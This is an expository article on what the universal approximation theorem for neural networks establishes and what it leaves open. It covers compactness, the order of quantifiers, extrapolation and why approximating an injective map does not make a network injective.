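# Existence proofs by universal approximation on compact domains: what they establish about neural networks and what they leave unconstructed

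## What the universal approximation theorem states

The universal approximation theorem states that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any margin of error greater than zero, there is a neural network whose output stays within that margin of the function's value at every input in the set. Three groups of researchers published versions of the theorem in 1989, and mathematicians have since extended it to many other kinds of network.

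The universal approximation theorem is an existence proof, meaning a proof that an object with certain properties exists, whether or not it shows how to obtain one. Writers on neural networks often cite the theorem to argue that a network can realise a particular map, such as an encoding that never gives two inputs the same output. How far the theorem supports that argument depends on its exact wording, which relies on a few definitions.

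### Networks, error and density

Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define a neuron as a function that takes a list of numbers x, forms a weighted sum of them, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a function σ to the result. The function σ is the activation function. A network with one hidden layer runs N such neurons, or units, side by side on the same input and adds up their outputs with a further set of weights:

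G(x) = Σ cᵢ σ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ), with i running from 1 to N.

Here wᵢ · x is the weighted sum of the inputs to unit i, bᵢ is the unit's bias, cᵢ is its output weight, and N is the width of the network. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and they determine the function it computes. A network with 10 inputs and 100 hidden units has 1,200 parameters, twelve for each hidden unit. The designer chooses the activation function beforehand, so it is not a parameter. The usual choices are the logistic sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1; the ReLU, which is max(t, 0); and, in older work, the threshold function, which is 0 for negative t and 1 otherwise.

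In ordinary finite-dimensional space, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded. The interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints is compact. The whole number line is not, because it is unbounded, and neither is the interval without its endpoints, because it is not closed. The uniform error of a network G against a target f on a compact set K is the largest gap |f(x) − G(x)| at any x in K, so a large gap at a single input makes the uniform error large. The tolerance ε is the largest uniform error one will accept.

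A family of functions is dense if, for every target function and every tolerance, some member of the family is within that tolerance of the target. Sutherland's University of British Columbia lecture notes, *Universal Approximation* (2025), compare this to fractions among the real numbers. No fraction equals √2, but there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. Density is a property of the whole family, not of any single fraction or network.

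An injective map sends different inputs to different outputs. On the interval from −1 to 1, the map 2x + 1 is injective, but x² is not, since it sends both ½ and −½ to ¼. Injectivity does not appear in the hypotheses or conclusions of the theorems below, so they apply to an injective continuous target in the same way as to any other continuous target.

### The theorems of 1989

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that the simplest networks, those without a hidden layer, can represent only a narrow class of functions. By the late 1980s, networks with hidden layers were doing well on many tasks. Their advocates often justified them with Andrey Kolmogorov's 1957 theorem that every continuous function of several variables is exactly a finite combination of continuous functions of one variable. In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, Hornik, Stinchcombe and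 White (1989) objected that this theorem did not match practice, because it needs a different, unknown function of one variable for each target, whereas engineers use the same standard activation function σ for every target and add units until the error is small enough.

Three papers proved versions of the theorem within months of each other. The first to reach a journal, in May 1988, was Funahashi's *On the Approximate Realization of Continuous Mappings by Neural Networks* (1989). Let σ be continuous, bounded, increasing and not constant, and let f be a continuous real-valued function on a compact set K. Then for any ε > 0 there exist a whole number N and real constants cᵢ, wᵢ and bᵢ such that G differs from f by less than ε everywhere on K. Funahashi also proved this for functions with several outputs, and for networks with any fixed number of hidden layers (at least one).

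Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, worked on the unit cube, where every input coordinate lies between 0 and 1. The function σ must be continuous and sigmoidal, which here means only that σ(t) tends to 1 as t goes to +∞ and to 0 as t goes to −∞; it need not increase steadily in between. For any such σ, the sums G are dense in the continuous functions on the cube, with closeness measured by uniform error. Cybenko proved this by contradiction. The result holds "providing that no constraints are placed on the number of nodes" or on the size of the weights, a condition that later citations tend to omit.

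Hornik and colleagues kept the requirement that σ never decreases but dropped continuity. Their squashing functions rise from 0 to 1 and may have jumps, so they include the threshold function. For every squashing function and every number of inputs, the networks are "uniformly dense on compacta", meaning dense on each compact set under uniform error. In a note added in proof, they acknowledge that they had not known of Funahashi's work and describe their theorem as a modest extension of it to discontinuous σ.

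All three results are about continuous targets, but a classifier's target is usually discontinuous because it jumps from one label to another at a boundary. A network with a continuous σ cannot approximate a jump from 0 to 1 with a uniform error below ½. Cybenko's theorem for classification is therefore weaker. It shows that some network is accurate outside a region of arbitrarily small volume, but it does not specify where that region lies.

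### Which activation functions work

In 1991 Hornik extended the result to every continuous σ that is bounded and not constant. This excluded the ReLU, which is unbounded. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) found the exact condition in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*. Let σ be bounded on every finite interval, with at most a negligible set of discontinuities. Then networks with one hidden layer are dense in the continuous functions on every compact set if and only if σ is not a polynomial.

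Polynomial activation functions fail because units of degree k can only add up to polynomials of degree k or less, however many units there are. Suppose σ(t) = t². Each unit computes (wx + b)², which is a quadratic in x, and a sum of quadratics is still a quadratic, so using more than three units adds no new functions. The best quadratic approximation to x³ on the interval from −1 to 1 has a uniform error of exactly ¼, so no width achieves a tolerance of 0.2.

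The other direction is harder to prove, but the main argument is short when σ is smooth. If two units have input weights that differ by a small amount h, their difference divided by h approaches the derivative of σ(wx + b) with respect to w as h shrinks. At w = 0 that derivative is x times σ′(b). Repeating the step k times gives xᵏ times the k-th derivative of σ at b. If σ is not a polynomial, none of its derivatives is zero everywhere, so for each k there is a b where the k-th derivative is nonzero, and networks can approximate every power of x arbitrarily closely. By Weierstrass's theorem, polynomials are dense in the continuous functions on an interval, so the networks are dense too.

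The biases also matter. Leshno and colleagues give the example of σ(t) = sin t with every bias set to zero. Every such network is an odd function, so its output at x = 0 is 0. Because cos 0 = 1, a network approximating the cosine has an error of 1 at that point, however wide it is. With biases, a single unit computes the cosine exactly, because cos x = sin(x + π/2).

### Deep networks and transformers

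Versions of the theorem exist for other architectures, under different conditions. *Universal Approximation with Deep Narrow Networks* (Kidger and Lyons, 2019) fixes the width at n + m + 2 for n inputs and m outputs and lets the number of layers grow. Such networks are dense for practically any activation function that is not a straight line, including nonlinear polynomials, because composing them raises the degree with every layer. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026), a tutorial, states that with a polynomial σ "the multilayered network cannot universally approximate", which is true only if the number of layers is fixed.

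For transformers, the architecture behind current language models, *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (2019) proves a version for continuous maps from a compact set of fixed-length sequences to sequences of the same shape. The proof needs positional encodings, which are extra inputs that mark each place in the sequence. The theorem also measures error differently, using an integral of the error, raised to a power p, over all inputs, as written out in *Sampled Transformer for Point Sets* (2023). This integral can be small even if the error is large on a small set of inputs, so the theorem cannot support an argument that requires a small error at every input. *Universal Approximation Theorem for a Single-Layer Transformer* (2025) gives a theorem for a transformer with one layer. Its construction divides the compact set into finitely many regions on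 which the target barely varies, and uses attention, the operation that relates positions in the sequence to one another, to select the region.

### A staircase with 100 units

In one dimension, a similar argument that cuts up the domain needs no advanced mathematics, and Sutherland gives it in full in half a page. Let g be a function on [0, 1] whose slope is at most M in absolute value, let σ be the threshold function, and let N be M/ε rounded up. Place breakpoints at bᵢ = iε/M for i = 0, 1, …, N − 1, and define a step function that equals g(bᵢ) from each breakpoint bᵢ until the next.

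The staircase can be written as a network with one unit for each breakpoint. Unit i has input weight 1 and bias −bᵢ, so it outputs 0 when x is below bᵢ and 1 otherwise. Its output weight is the height of the step at bᵢ, which is g(0) for the first unit and g(bᵢ) − g(bᵢ₋₁) for each later one. If bₖ is the last breakpoint at or below x, then units 0 to k output 1, and their output weights add up to g(bₖ) because the intermediate terms cancel. Since x is at most ε/M from bₖ, g(x) differs from g(bₖ) by at most M · ε/M = ε.

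With M = 1 and ε = 0.01, the recipe gives 100 units. For example, g(x) = x²/2 has slope x, which never exceeds 1. The output weight of unit i is (2i − 1)/20,000, except for unit 0, whose weight is g(0) = 0.

| Unit | Input weight | Bias | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.01 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.02 | 0.00015 |
| 50 | 1 | −0.50 | 0.00495 |
| 99 | 1 | −0.99 | 0.00985 |

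At x = 0.505, units 0 to 50 are on, and the network outputs 0.125, while the true value is about 0.1275. The error is largest at the right-hand end, where the network outputs 0.49005 and the true value is 0.5, a difference of 0.00995.

A hundred units are enough here, but Sutherland points out that a new step is necessary only once g has moved by ε, and since x²/2 rises by just 0.5 in total, 50 well-placed steps would do. Steep enough logistic sigmoids can also replace the threshold functions. The error then rises only slightly above ε, but the input weights must be large.

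The argument doesn't need the slope bound either. The square root of x is infinitely steep at 0, but it never changes by more than √δ over a distance δ, so steps of width 0.0001 approximate it to within 0.01. Every continuous function on a compact set has a small enough step width for each tolerance.

### The order of the quantifiers

The theorem states that for every continuous target f, every compact set K and every tolerance ε > 0, there exist a width N and a setting of the parameters such that |f(x) − G(x)| < ε for every x in K. Petersen and Zech's definition of a universal approximator puts the quantifiers in the same order. Because the width and parameters come after the target, the set and the tolerance, they may depend on all three, and a change in any of the three may require a new network.

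The claim would be false for threshold units if one width had to serve every target. The output of a width-100 network can change at no more than 100 places, whatever its parameters. If the target zigzags between 0 and 1 in 101 straight legs of equal length, at least one leg has no change point inside it. Along that leg the network's output is constant while the target goes from one extreme to the other, so the error is at least ½. The same argument rules out any fixed width n, using a zigzag with n + 1 legs. *Negative results for approximation using single layer and multilayer feedforward neural networks* (2018) proves similar limits for networks of fixed size with several hidden layers, when σ consists of finitely many polynomial pieces, as the ReLU does, or is a ratio of polynomials.

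A single width can be enough for every function in a restricted class. In the staircase construction, 100 threshold units are enough for every function on the interval whose slope stays within 1, and only the output weights differ from one function to the next. The same construction uses 10,100 units for the zigzag with 101 legs, which has slope 101. Chong (2020), in *A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks*, found that 10 hidden units suffice for every tolerance ε if the targets are polynomials in two variables of degree at most 3. Only the parameters change as ε shrinks. For continuous targets in general, Chong's bound on the width grows as the tolerance tightens.

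A single width can also serve every continuous target if the activation function is designed for the purpose. For one variable, Petersen and Zech list the polynomials with rational coefficients, place each on its own stretch of the number line, and join the stretches with straight lines. The resulting continuous σ contains a close copy of every continuous function. One unit is then enough, since its weight and bias only have to map the input to the right stretch. *A single hidden layer feedforward network with only one neuron* (2016) proves a theorem of this type. For d variables, Petersen and Zech need two hidden layers of width 2d² + d, which is still the same for every target and every tolerance. They add that no practical algorithm can efficiently find the parameters, and they take the example as a warning against reading too much into universality. The warning seems right, because the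 construction moves all the difficulty of approximating the target out of the width and into one parameter of enormous size and precision.

The theorem would also change if the parameters had to be chosen before the tolerance. One network would then have to meet every tolerance, so its error would be zero. Funahashi noted that this is generally impossible with sigmoid units. Sums of sigmoid units are smooth, so they cannot equal |x|, which has a corner at 0, though they can approximate it as closely as desired. If instead the network could be chosen after x, the statement would be true but useless, because a constant network can match f at any single input.

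### Existence, finding and accuracy on new inputs

The theorem concerns expressivity, meaning which functions a network can compute under some choice of parameters. Most of those who proved it made this limit clear. Cybenko wrote of having "focused only on existence", and Leshno and colleagues warned at the outset that their paper "does not concern learning". Existence alone is a weak guarantee. Sutherland observes that some network approximates the next bit of a very clever person's reply to any text of up to 128,000 bytes, and so does some enormous decision tree.

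Whether a given training procedure can reach suitable parameters with feasible data and time is a separate question, called learnability. The staircase construction uses the exact value of g at 100 chosen points and a guarantee about its slope everywhere else. Training normally has neither, and instead adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the error on a finite sample of inputs with their correct outputs. The usual procedures do this by following the slope of the error, which makes them poorly suited to the staircase network. A tiny change to the bias of a threshold unit almost never changes the output on any example in the sample, so the slope is almost always zero. Cybenko cited the lack of good training algorithms as the reason engineers used such units less.

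Hornik and colleagues listed three things that could still go wrong once existence was settled: inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or no deterministic relation between input and target. "Inadequate learning" covers two distinct failures. Training may fail to fit the sample, or the network may fit the sample but fail to generalise, giving wrong answers on inputs that training did not use.

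The staircase for x²/2 shows how wide the gap can be. If the sample consists of the eleven points 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, the 100-unit network is within 0.01 of the target on all of them. Two more threshold units, one that switches on at 0.04 with output weight 5 and one that switches on at 0.06 with output weight −5, cancel everywhere except between 0.04 and 0.06, where the sample has no points. Adding them leaves the error on the sample unchanged but makes the network wrong by about 5 at x = 0.05.

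## Why the theorem is limited to compact input sets

The staircase construction needs only finitely many steps because the interval has finite length and the target's slope is bounded. On a general compact set, finitely many pieces are still enough because every continuous function there is bounded and uniformly continuous. Uniform continuity means that for each tolerance ε there is a single distance δ such that the function changes by less than ε between any two inputs in the set closer than δ. A compact set is also bounded, so it fits inside a box that can be divided into finitely many small cubes. If the cubes are small enough, the function varies by less than ε within each one, so a finite list of numbers, one per cube, describes it to within ε. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, identifies uniform continuity as the basic fact behind many constructive proofs. Less direct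 proofs also rely on compactness. Hornik and colleagues used the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which extends Weierstrass's result on polynomials to other families of continuous functions on a compact set.

The input set must be both closed and bounded. On the interval (0, 1], which is bounded but not closed, 1/x is continuous but grows without limit as x approaches 0. A network with a continuous σ is also continuous at 0, so its output stays bounded nearby and its error is infinite. The function sin(1/x) stays between −1 and 1 but oscillates between them infinitely often as x approaches 0. The network's output approaches a single value there, so its error is at least 1, no better than that of a network that always outputs 0.

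Without boundedness, the number of pieces grows without limit in a different way. The slope of x² at x is 2x, so the steps must get narrower farther from zero. On the interval from 0 to R, the staircase recipe takes 2R²/ε units. At a tolerance of ε = 0.01, that is 200 units for R = 1, 20,000 for R = 10 and two million for R = 100, so no finite number is enough for the whole line.

### Sine and square on the whole line

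A cleverer construction would not remove the restriction to compact sets. Van Nuland (2023), in *Noncompact uniform universal approximation*, calls it a common misconception that networks can uniformly approximate every continuous function on an unbounded space, and gives sin x and eˣ as counterexamples for all but specially tailored activation functions.

For ReLU networks, the theorem does not extend to the whole real line, and the sine function is a counterexample. In a network with one input and one hidden layer, each unit has at most one corner, where its weighted sum crosses zero. To the right of the last corner, every unit is either 0 or a straight line, so the network outputs αx + β for constants α and β. If α is not 0, the output grows without bound in absolute value while the sine stays between −1 and 1. If α is 0, the output is constant while the sine keeps reaching both 1 and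 −1, so the maximum error is at least 1. Extra layers don't change this. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) proved in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* that a ReLU network of any fixed depth and width approaches a linear function along every ray from the origin. Networks built from tanh, a sigmoid that runs from −1 to 1, approach a constant.

Sigmoid networks fail to approximate x² on the whole real line for an even simpler reason. The output of a network with one hidden layer can never exceed the sum of the absolute values of its output weights, while x² grows without bound.

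These statements concern behaviour infinitely far out, but trained networks depart from their targets much sooner. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 64 hidden units on x² between −3 and 3 and evaluated them out to ±6. All of them fitted the training interval almost exactly and drifted away just outside it. The sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, though the target reaches 36 at ±6. A network using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, output about 1,100 at x = 200, where the target is 40,000. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) reports that the output of ReLU networks becomes linear "almost immediately outside the training data range".

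A network can still succeed outside the set. Rocha and colleagues point out that a ReLU network trained on |x|, over an interval that contains the corner, extrapolates with essentially no error. It succeeds because the target is linear on both sides of the corner and the activation function makes the network extrapolate linearly. The universal approximation theorem gives no reason to expect this success.

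### The set comes before the network

The theorem applies to any compact set, however large, but approximation on ever larger sets does not guarantee approximation on the whole line. For every n, there is a network that is within 1/n of the sine function on the interval from −n to n. The error of this sequence of networks shrinks to zero on each compact set, a property that Petersen and Zech call compact convergence. Yet if the units are ReLUs, every network in the sequence has a worst-case error of at least 1 over the whole line.

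The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the error stays small within any fixed distance outside the chosen set. Suppose a network is within ε of its target on the interval from 0 to 1, and we add a ReLU unit that outputs max(x − 1, 0), with an output weight of 1,000,000. The new unit is exactly 0 on the whole interval, so the network stays within ε there, but at x = 1.01 the unit adds 10,000 to the network's output. Continuity keeps the error small for some distance past the endpoint, but a larger weight can make that distance arbitrarily short. As van Nuland observes, theorems of this type do not rule out errors that grow exponentially, or faster, with the size of the input.

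### Targets with jumps

Classification has a different problem, since its target functions are discontinuous even when the inputs are bounded. Cybenko's theorem for classifiers uses Lusin's theorem, which implies that any measurable labelling of the unit cube agrees with some continuous function except on a set of arbitrarily small volume. A network can approximate that continuous function over the whole cube, but the theorem does not show where the exceptional set is.

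For a single closed region, Cybenko improved on this by replacing the jump with a ramp that equals 1 on the region and falls steadily to 0 at a distance ε from it. If outputs above ½ count as "inside", a network within ½ of the ramp correctly classifies every point in the region and every point at least ε away from it. Any mistakes lie in a thin shell just outside the boundary. For a disc of radius 0.3 in the unit square and ε = 0.01, the shell takes up about 1.9 per cent of the square.

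Volume is a poor measure of risk if the inputs cluster near the boundary, so Hornik and colleagues weighted inputs by how often they occur. One of their corollaries covers every measurable target, which includes practically any function one could write down, and every probability distribution over the inputs, even on an unbounded space. For any ε, there is a compact set that contains the input with probability at least 1 − ε, and a network that is within ε of the target on that set. The user can choose any compact set when the target is continuous, but in this corollary the set "must be specially chosen", and the one used in the proof leaves out the places where the target is hard to approximate.

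In an extreme case, the target is 1 at every rational number between 0 and 1, and 0 at every other number. A number drawn uniformly at random from this interval is rational with probability 0, so a network that always outputs 0 satisfies the corollary for every ε. Yet this network is wrong at every number in the interval that a computer can store in a standard numerical format, because all of those numbers are rational.

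A network can have a small average error and still be far off at some inputs. Suppose the target jumps from 0 to 1 at x = ½, and a network replaces the jump with a straight ramp of width δ centred there. Its average error over the interval from 0 to 1 is δ/4, which shrinks to zero as the ramp narrows, but its uniform error remains ½. Cybenko proved that networks of bounded sigmoidal units, including threshold units, come arbitrarily close in average error to any integrable target on the cube, even one with jumps. This is enough for claims about typical performance, but not for an argument about two particular inputs.

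### Finite input sets and lookup tables

A finite set of points is closed and bounded, so it is compact, and every function on it is continuous because no input has others arbitrarily close to it. Hornik and colleagues proved that, for any n distinct points and any prescribed outputs, some network with n hidden units reproduces the outputs exactly, not just approximately, provided that σ reaches 0 and 1 rather than only approaching them.

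The proof reuses the staircase construction. We choose a direction along which no two points have the same position, sort the points by position, and add one step per point. For example, the exclusive-or function is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. The sum 2x₁ + x₂ takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the four possible inputs, and the corresponding outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0. Two threshold units compute the function exactly, one switching on at 1 with output weight 1 and the other switching on at 3 with output weight −1. The other two steps have height zero, so they need no units.

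As a claim about which functions are possible, this differs little from saying that a lookup table exists. A table with n rows also reproduces any n outputs, and its existence is not evidence that the function has a pattern or that a machine could discover it. Unlike the table, the network returns an answer for inputs outside the list, but that answer depends on the direction chosen for the sorting, which is unrelated to the target. It would be more interesting to claim that a network much smaller than the table is enough, but whether that is true depends on the function. To tell whether a string of 20 bits contains an odd number of ones, a table needs 1,048,576 rows, while a network needs only 20 threshold units applied to the sum of the bits, with output weights alternating between 1 and −1. The network can be this small because the function is regular, and the general theorem does not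 use that regularity.

Digital inputs are finite in this sense. There are about 10²⁴¹ possible strings of 100 bytes, the length of an ordinary sentence, and about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels of brightness. The exact-fit theorem applies to both sets, and its proof uses one unit for each string or image. For images, one can instead treat brightness as continuous and hope that the target changes slowly with it. This hope is less reasonable for text, because changing one character can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

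Without a limit on text length, the approximation can fail. The texts "a", "aa", "aaa" and so on can be encoded as the numbers 0.1, 0.11, 0.111 and so on. These numbers all lie between 0 and 1 but approach 1/9, which corresponds to no finite text, so the set is bounded but not closed. Suppose the target is 1 for texts of even length and 0 for texts of odd length. A network with a continuous σ gives nearly equal outputs for consecutive texts once they are long enough, while the target keeps alternating, so the error is at least ½ at any width.

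### Open and shifting inputs

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) object that the theorem covers fixed functions on compact domains, whereas natural systems have "open, shifting domains". They raise this objection as part of their case that artificial general intelligence is impossible, but it deserves a separate answer.

An open-ended environment alone is little obstacle to applying the theorem. Hornik and colleagues noted that the compactness condition holds whenever the input values are bounded, and physical devices bound them. An 8-bit camera pixel takes one of 256 values however bright the scene is. A machine that reads the last hour of a camera's output therefore has a finite set of possible inputs, even if what might happen in front of the lens is unlimited.

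If the camera moves from a city to a desert, the mix of inputs changes, but a uniform error bound still holds because it covers every input in the set, common or rare. A bound on average error may not hold, since the errors could be concentrated on desert images. Landgrebe and Smith are right that the theorem presupposes a stable target. If the correct output for the same input changes over time, there is no single function to approximate, unless the input also includes whatever the output depends on, such as the date.

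Their objection applies more strongly to training than to existence. They argue that a small error on the training data predicts future error only if future inputs come from the same distribution, and specifying a compact set doesn't ensure that. It also doesn't ensure that there are enough data to cover the set. Images of 28 by 28 pixels occupy a cube with 784 dimensions, and dividing each side into ten gives 10⁷⁸⁴ cells, nearly all of them empty even with a billion training images. Glazunov and Zarras (2023) remark in *Vacant Holes for Unsupervised Detection of the Outliers in Compact Latent Representation* that the compactness condition is "often overlooked". They scaled their inputs to such a cube for experiments on detecting anomalous images, so an anomalous image and an ordinary one can belong to the same compact set.

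How densely the training points cover the input set affects the error even in one dimension. When Rocha and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 12 hidden units on x² between −3 and 3, the error was 0.399 with 5 evenly spaced training points and 0.052 with 150. The compact set, target and width were the same, so the existence theorem applies equally to both cases.

### Theorems for unbounded domains

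Several theorems extend beyond compact sets, but each is weaker in some other respect. One approach is to choose an activation function that already has the target's behaviour at infinity. Ziyin and colleagues use σ(t) = t + sin²t and prove that, with enough units, one hidden layer approximates any continuous, piecewise smooth periodic function uniformly on the whole line. Three units represent the sine exactly, because the linear parts cancel in σ(x/2 + π/4) + σ(−x/2 − π/4) = 1 + sin x, and a third unit with input weight 0 can remove the 1. But such a network grows at most linearly, so it cannot approximate x² uniformly on the whole line.

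Another option is to restrict the targets. Van Nuland proved that networks with one hidden layer, using either sigmoid or ReLU activations, can uniformly approximate every continuous function that tends to 0 far from the origin in all directions. This restriction still involves compactness indirectly. Adding a single "point at infinity" to the space makes it compact, as if bending a line round into a circle, and the permitted targets are the continuous functions on this compact space that are 0 at the added point.

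Depth also affects which continuous functions a network can approximate on an unbounded domain, though not on a compact one. van Nuland considers a smoothed version of logical AND on the plane, which is 1 when both inputs are at least 1 and 0 when either is at most 0. Along any line through the origin, the output of a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units approaches a limit at each end. Each unit contributes the same amount to the total of these two limits on every line except the one along which its weighted sum does not change, so the total is the same for almost all lines. For the AND function, the total is 1 on some lines and 0 on others. The network's total must therefore be off by at least ½ on some line, which means its limit is off by at least ¼ at one end of that line. A network with two hidden layers can approximate the function to any tolerance.

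A third group of theorems changes the definition of error. Neufeld and Schmocker (2024), in *Universal approximation results for neural networks with non-polynomial activation function*, divide the error at each input u by a weight (1 + |u|)^γ, with γ > 0 fixed in advance. Networks with a non-polynomial activation σ can then approximate, to any tolerance in this weighted error, every continuous target that grows more slowly than the weight, provided that σ does too. For the target x², any γ above 2 works. With γ = 3 and a tolerance of 0.01, the permitted error at x = 99 is 10,000, which is more than the target's value of 9,801. With a smaller γ, the permitted error still exceeds the target eventually, but at larger inputs, because the weight must grow faster than the target. They also prove a version for average error, which requires a probability distribution that makes very large inputs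 rare enough.

Researchers have extended the weighted approach to inputs that are entire paths, such as the history of a price. In these infinite-dimensional spaces a closed and bounded set need not be compact, so the usual theorem covers even less. *Weighted universal approximation of differentiable maps on infinite-dimensional manifolds* (2026) gives the practical motive that test paths may fall outside a compact set of training paths fixed in advance. *Global universality via discrete-time signatures* (2026) proves a similar result with a weighted form of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. These weighted theorems guarantee that an approximating network exists for paths outside the compact set too, but the error they allow on a path grows with the path's weight.

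## Approximating an injective map does not make the network injective

A function can be close to an injective map without being injective. The argument that a network can realise an injective map usually overlooks this. It starts with a target f that is continuous and injective on a compact set K. By the universal approximation theorem, for any tolerance ε > 0 there is a network G within ε of f everywhere on K. These steps are correct, but the argument then concludes that some network realises f and so never gives two different inputs the same output. This doesn't follow, because the theorem only shows that G is close to f, not equal to it.

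A network of threshold units is never injective on an interval, because its output changes at only finitely many points and is constant between them. Approximating an injective target more closely makes these constant steps shorter but doesn't remove them. For example, the 100-unit staircase for x²/2 has the same output for all inputs from 0.50 up to 0.51, although x²/2 is injective on [0, 1].

ReLU networks can be injective, but the universal approximation theorem doesn't show that a network approximating an injective map is injective. For example, f(x) = x³ is increasing, and therefore injective, on [−1, 1]. A network with 36 ReLU units can stay within 0.001 of f and still be constant on [−0.1, 0.1]. Eighteen units compute max(x − a, 0) for a = 0.10, 0.15, ..., 0.95, and the other eighteen compute max(−x − a, 0) for the same values of a. All 36 are 0 when x is between −0.1 and 0.1, so the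 network outputs 0 there, with an error of at most 0.1³ = 0.001. To the right of 0.1, we choose the output weights so that the network joins points 0.05 apart on the curve x³ − 0.001 with straight lines. Each line rises above that curve by at most 0.001875, so the error stays between −0.001 and 0.000875. To the left of −0.1, we use the same output weights with opposite signs, which gives errors of the same size.

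Two more ReLU units can add 0.0001x to the output. The network then increases everywhere, so it is injective, and it is still within 0.001 of x³. An injective network and one that maps a tenth of the input set to a single output can therefore both approximate x³ to within 0.001.

### What closeness does guarantee

A weaker conclusion does follow. For a distance δ > 0, let η(δ) be the smallest distance between f(x) and f(y) over all pairs of inputs in K that are at least δ apart. The set of these pairs is compact because K is compact, and the distance between the two outputs varies continuously over the set, so some pair attains the minimum. The two inputs in that pair are different and f is injective, so η(δ) > 0.

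Now let G be a network within ε of f. Its output at each input is at most ε from the output of f, so for any two inputs at least δ apart,

|G(x) − G(y)| ≥ |f(x) − f(y)| − 2ε ≥ η(δ) − 2ε.

If ε is less than η(δ)/2, the right-hand side is positive, and the network keeps all such inputs apart.

The argument needs compactness. The map from x to (cos 2πx, sin 2πx) wraps the interval [0, 1) once round a circle. It is injective because the interval leaves out the endpoint 1, but it sends 0 and 0.999 to almost the same point. Inputs at least ½ apart can have outputs arbitrarily close together, so there is no positive lower bound η(½) on the distance between their outputs.

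For the cubic, η(δ) is exactly δ³/4. The cubes of two inputs with midpoint c and distance d differ by 3c²d + d³/4. For inputs at least δ apart, this difference is smallest when c = 0 and d = δ. To guarantee that inputs 0.1 apart have different outputs, ε must be below 0.000125. For inputs 0.01 apart, it must be below 0.000000125, a thousand times smaller. At ε = 0.001, the guarantee covers only inputs more than 0.2 apart, and this threshold cannot be lowered because the flat network gives −0.1 and 0.1 the same output.

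On an interval, η(δ) shrinks to zero as δ does, so no single error tolerance works for every δ. In a sequence of networks whose errors shrink toward zero, later networks separate closer inputs, but each may still map two distinct inputs to the same output.

This difficulty disappears if K is finite, as it is when the inputs are texts of bounded length. Let δ be the smallest distance between any two inputs. Every network with an error below η(δ)/2 is then injective on K. This tolerance can still be very small. If the inputs to the cubic are 256 evenly spaced levels from −1 to 1, the two middle levels are ±1/255. Their cubes differ by 2/255³, so ε must be below 1/255³, or about 0.00000006.

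### Recovering the input with a second network

People often want an injective map so that they can recover the input from the output, and approximation can be enough for this. If f is continuous and injective on a compact set K, its inverse is continuous on f(K), a standard fact that *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2021) applies to injective networks. Since f(K) is also compact, the universal approximation theorem applies to the inverse, and a second network H can approximate it.

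One complication is that the outputs of G lie near f(K) but not necessarily in it, and the inverse of f has no values outside f(K). Tietze's extension theorem supplies a continuous function h on the whole output space that agrees with the inverse on f(K). Suppose we want to recover every input to within τ. On the compact region within distance 1 of f(K), h is uniformly continuous, so there is a distance ρ < 1 such that h changes by less than τ/2 between points closer than ρ. Choose G within ρ of f, and H within τ/2 of h on that region. Then

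|H(G(x)) − x| ≤ |H(G(x)) − h(G(x))| + |h(G(x)) − h(f(x))| < τ.

G does not have to be injective, but we have to choose τ before G. Once G is fixed, if G(x) = G(y), any second network H returns the same output for both inputs, so its error on at least one of them is at least half the distance between them. The flat network merges inputs that are 0.2 apart, so no second network, however large, can recover every input with an error below 0.1.

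Inverting the map can also magnify small errors. Inputs whose cubes differ by ε can be as far apart as the cube root of 4ε. Even if the second step computes the cube root exactly, an error of 0.001 in the first network can become an error of about 0.16 in the recovered input. To keep the final error within 0.01, the first network's error must be at most 0.00000025.

### Targets that no injective map can approximate

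Some continuous functions have no injective function near them, and how often this happens depends on the number of outputs. With one input and one output, a continuous injective function on an interval is either strictly increasing or strictly decreasing. The sine function on [−π, π] is neither. Puthawala and colleagues use it as their example and state that no injective function, neural network or otherwise, comes within 1 of it. That claim is too strong, because 0.01x is injective and its largest error is about 0.984, near x = π/2.

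For continuous injective functions, the correct bound is ½. Suppose such a function N had an error of at most ½. Sine is 1 at π/2 and 0 at π, so N(π/2) would be at least ½ and N(π) at most ½, and N could not be strictly increasing. Sine is −1 at −π/2, so N(−π/2) would be at most −½, which is less than N(π/2), and N could not be strictly decreasing. The error must therefore exceed ½, though it can be as close to ½ as desired. The function that equals x between −½ and ½ and is constant on either side has an error of exactly ½. Adding 0.001x makes it injective and raises the error to about 0.503.

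No such bound holds for discontinuous injective functions. For example, rounding sin x down to two decimal places and adding 0.001(x + π), which is always less than 0.01, gives a function within 0.01 of the sine. This function is injective because the added term identifies x among all inputs that share a rounded value. ReLU networks are continuous, so they cannot use this construction. Puthawala and colleagues are therefore still right, after the correction, that injective networks with one input and one output cannot approximate every continuous function.

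A second output is not enough either. *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation* (Yang, Zhou and Zhou, 2025) describes a path in the plane that runs right from (−1, 0) to (2, 0), up to (2, 2), left to (0, 2) and down to (0, −1), crossing its own first leg at the origin. Any continuous path that stays within ½ of it in each coordinate must also cross itself, because one part goes from left to right past the origin, another goes from top to bottom, and in the plane the two must meet. The proof uses the Poincaré–Miranda theorem, a version of the intermediate value theorem for several variables. In three dimensions, one part could pass over the other.

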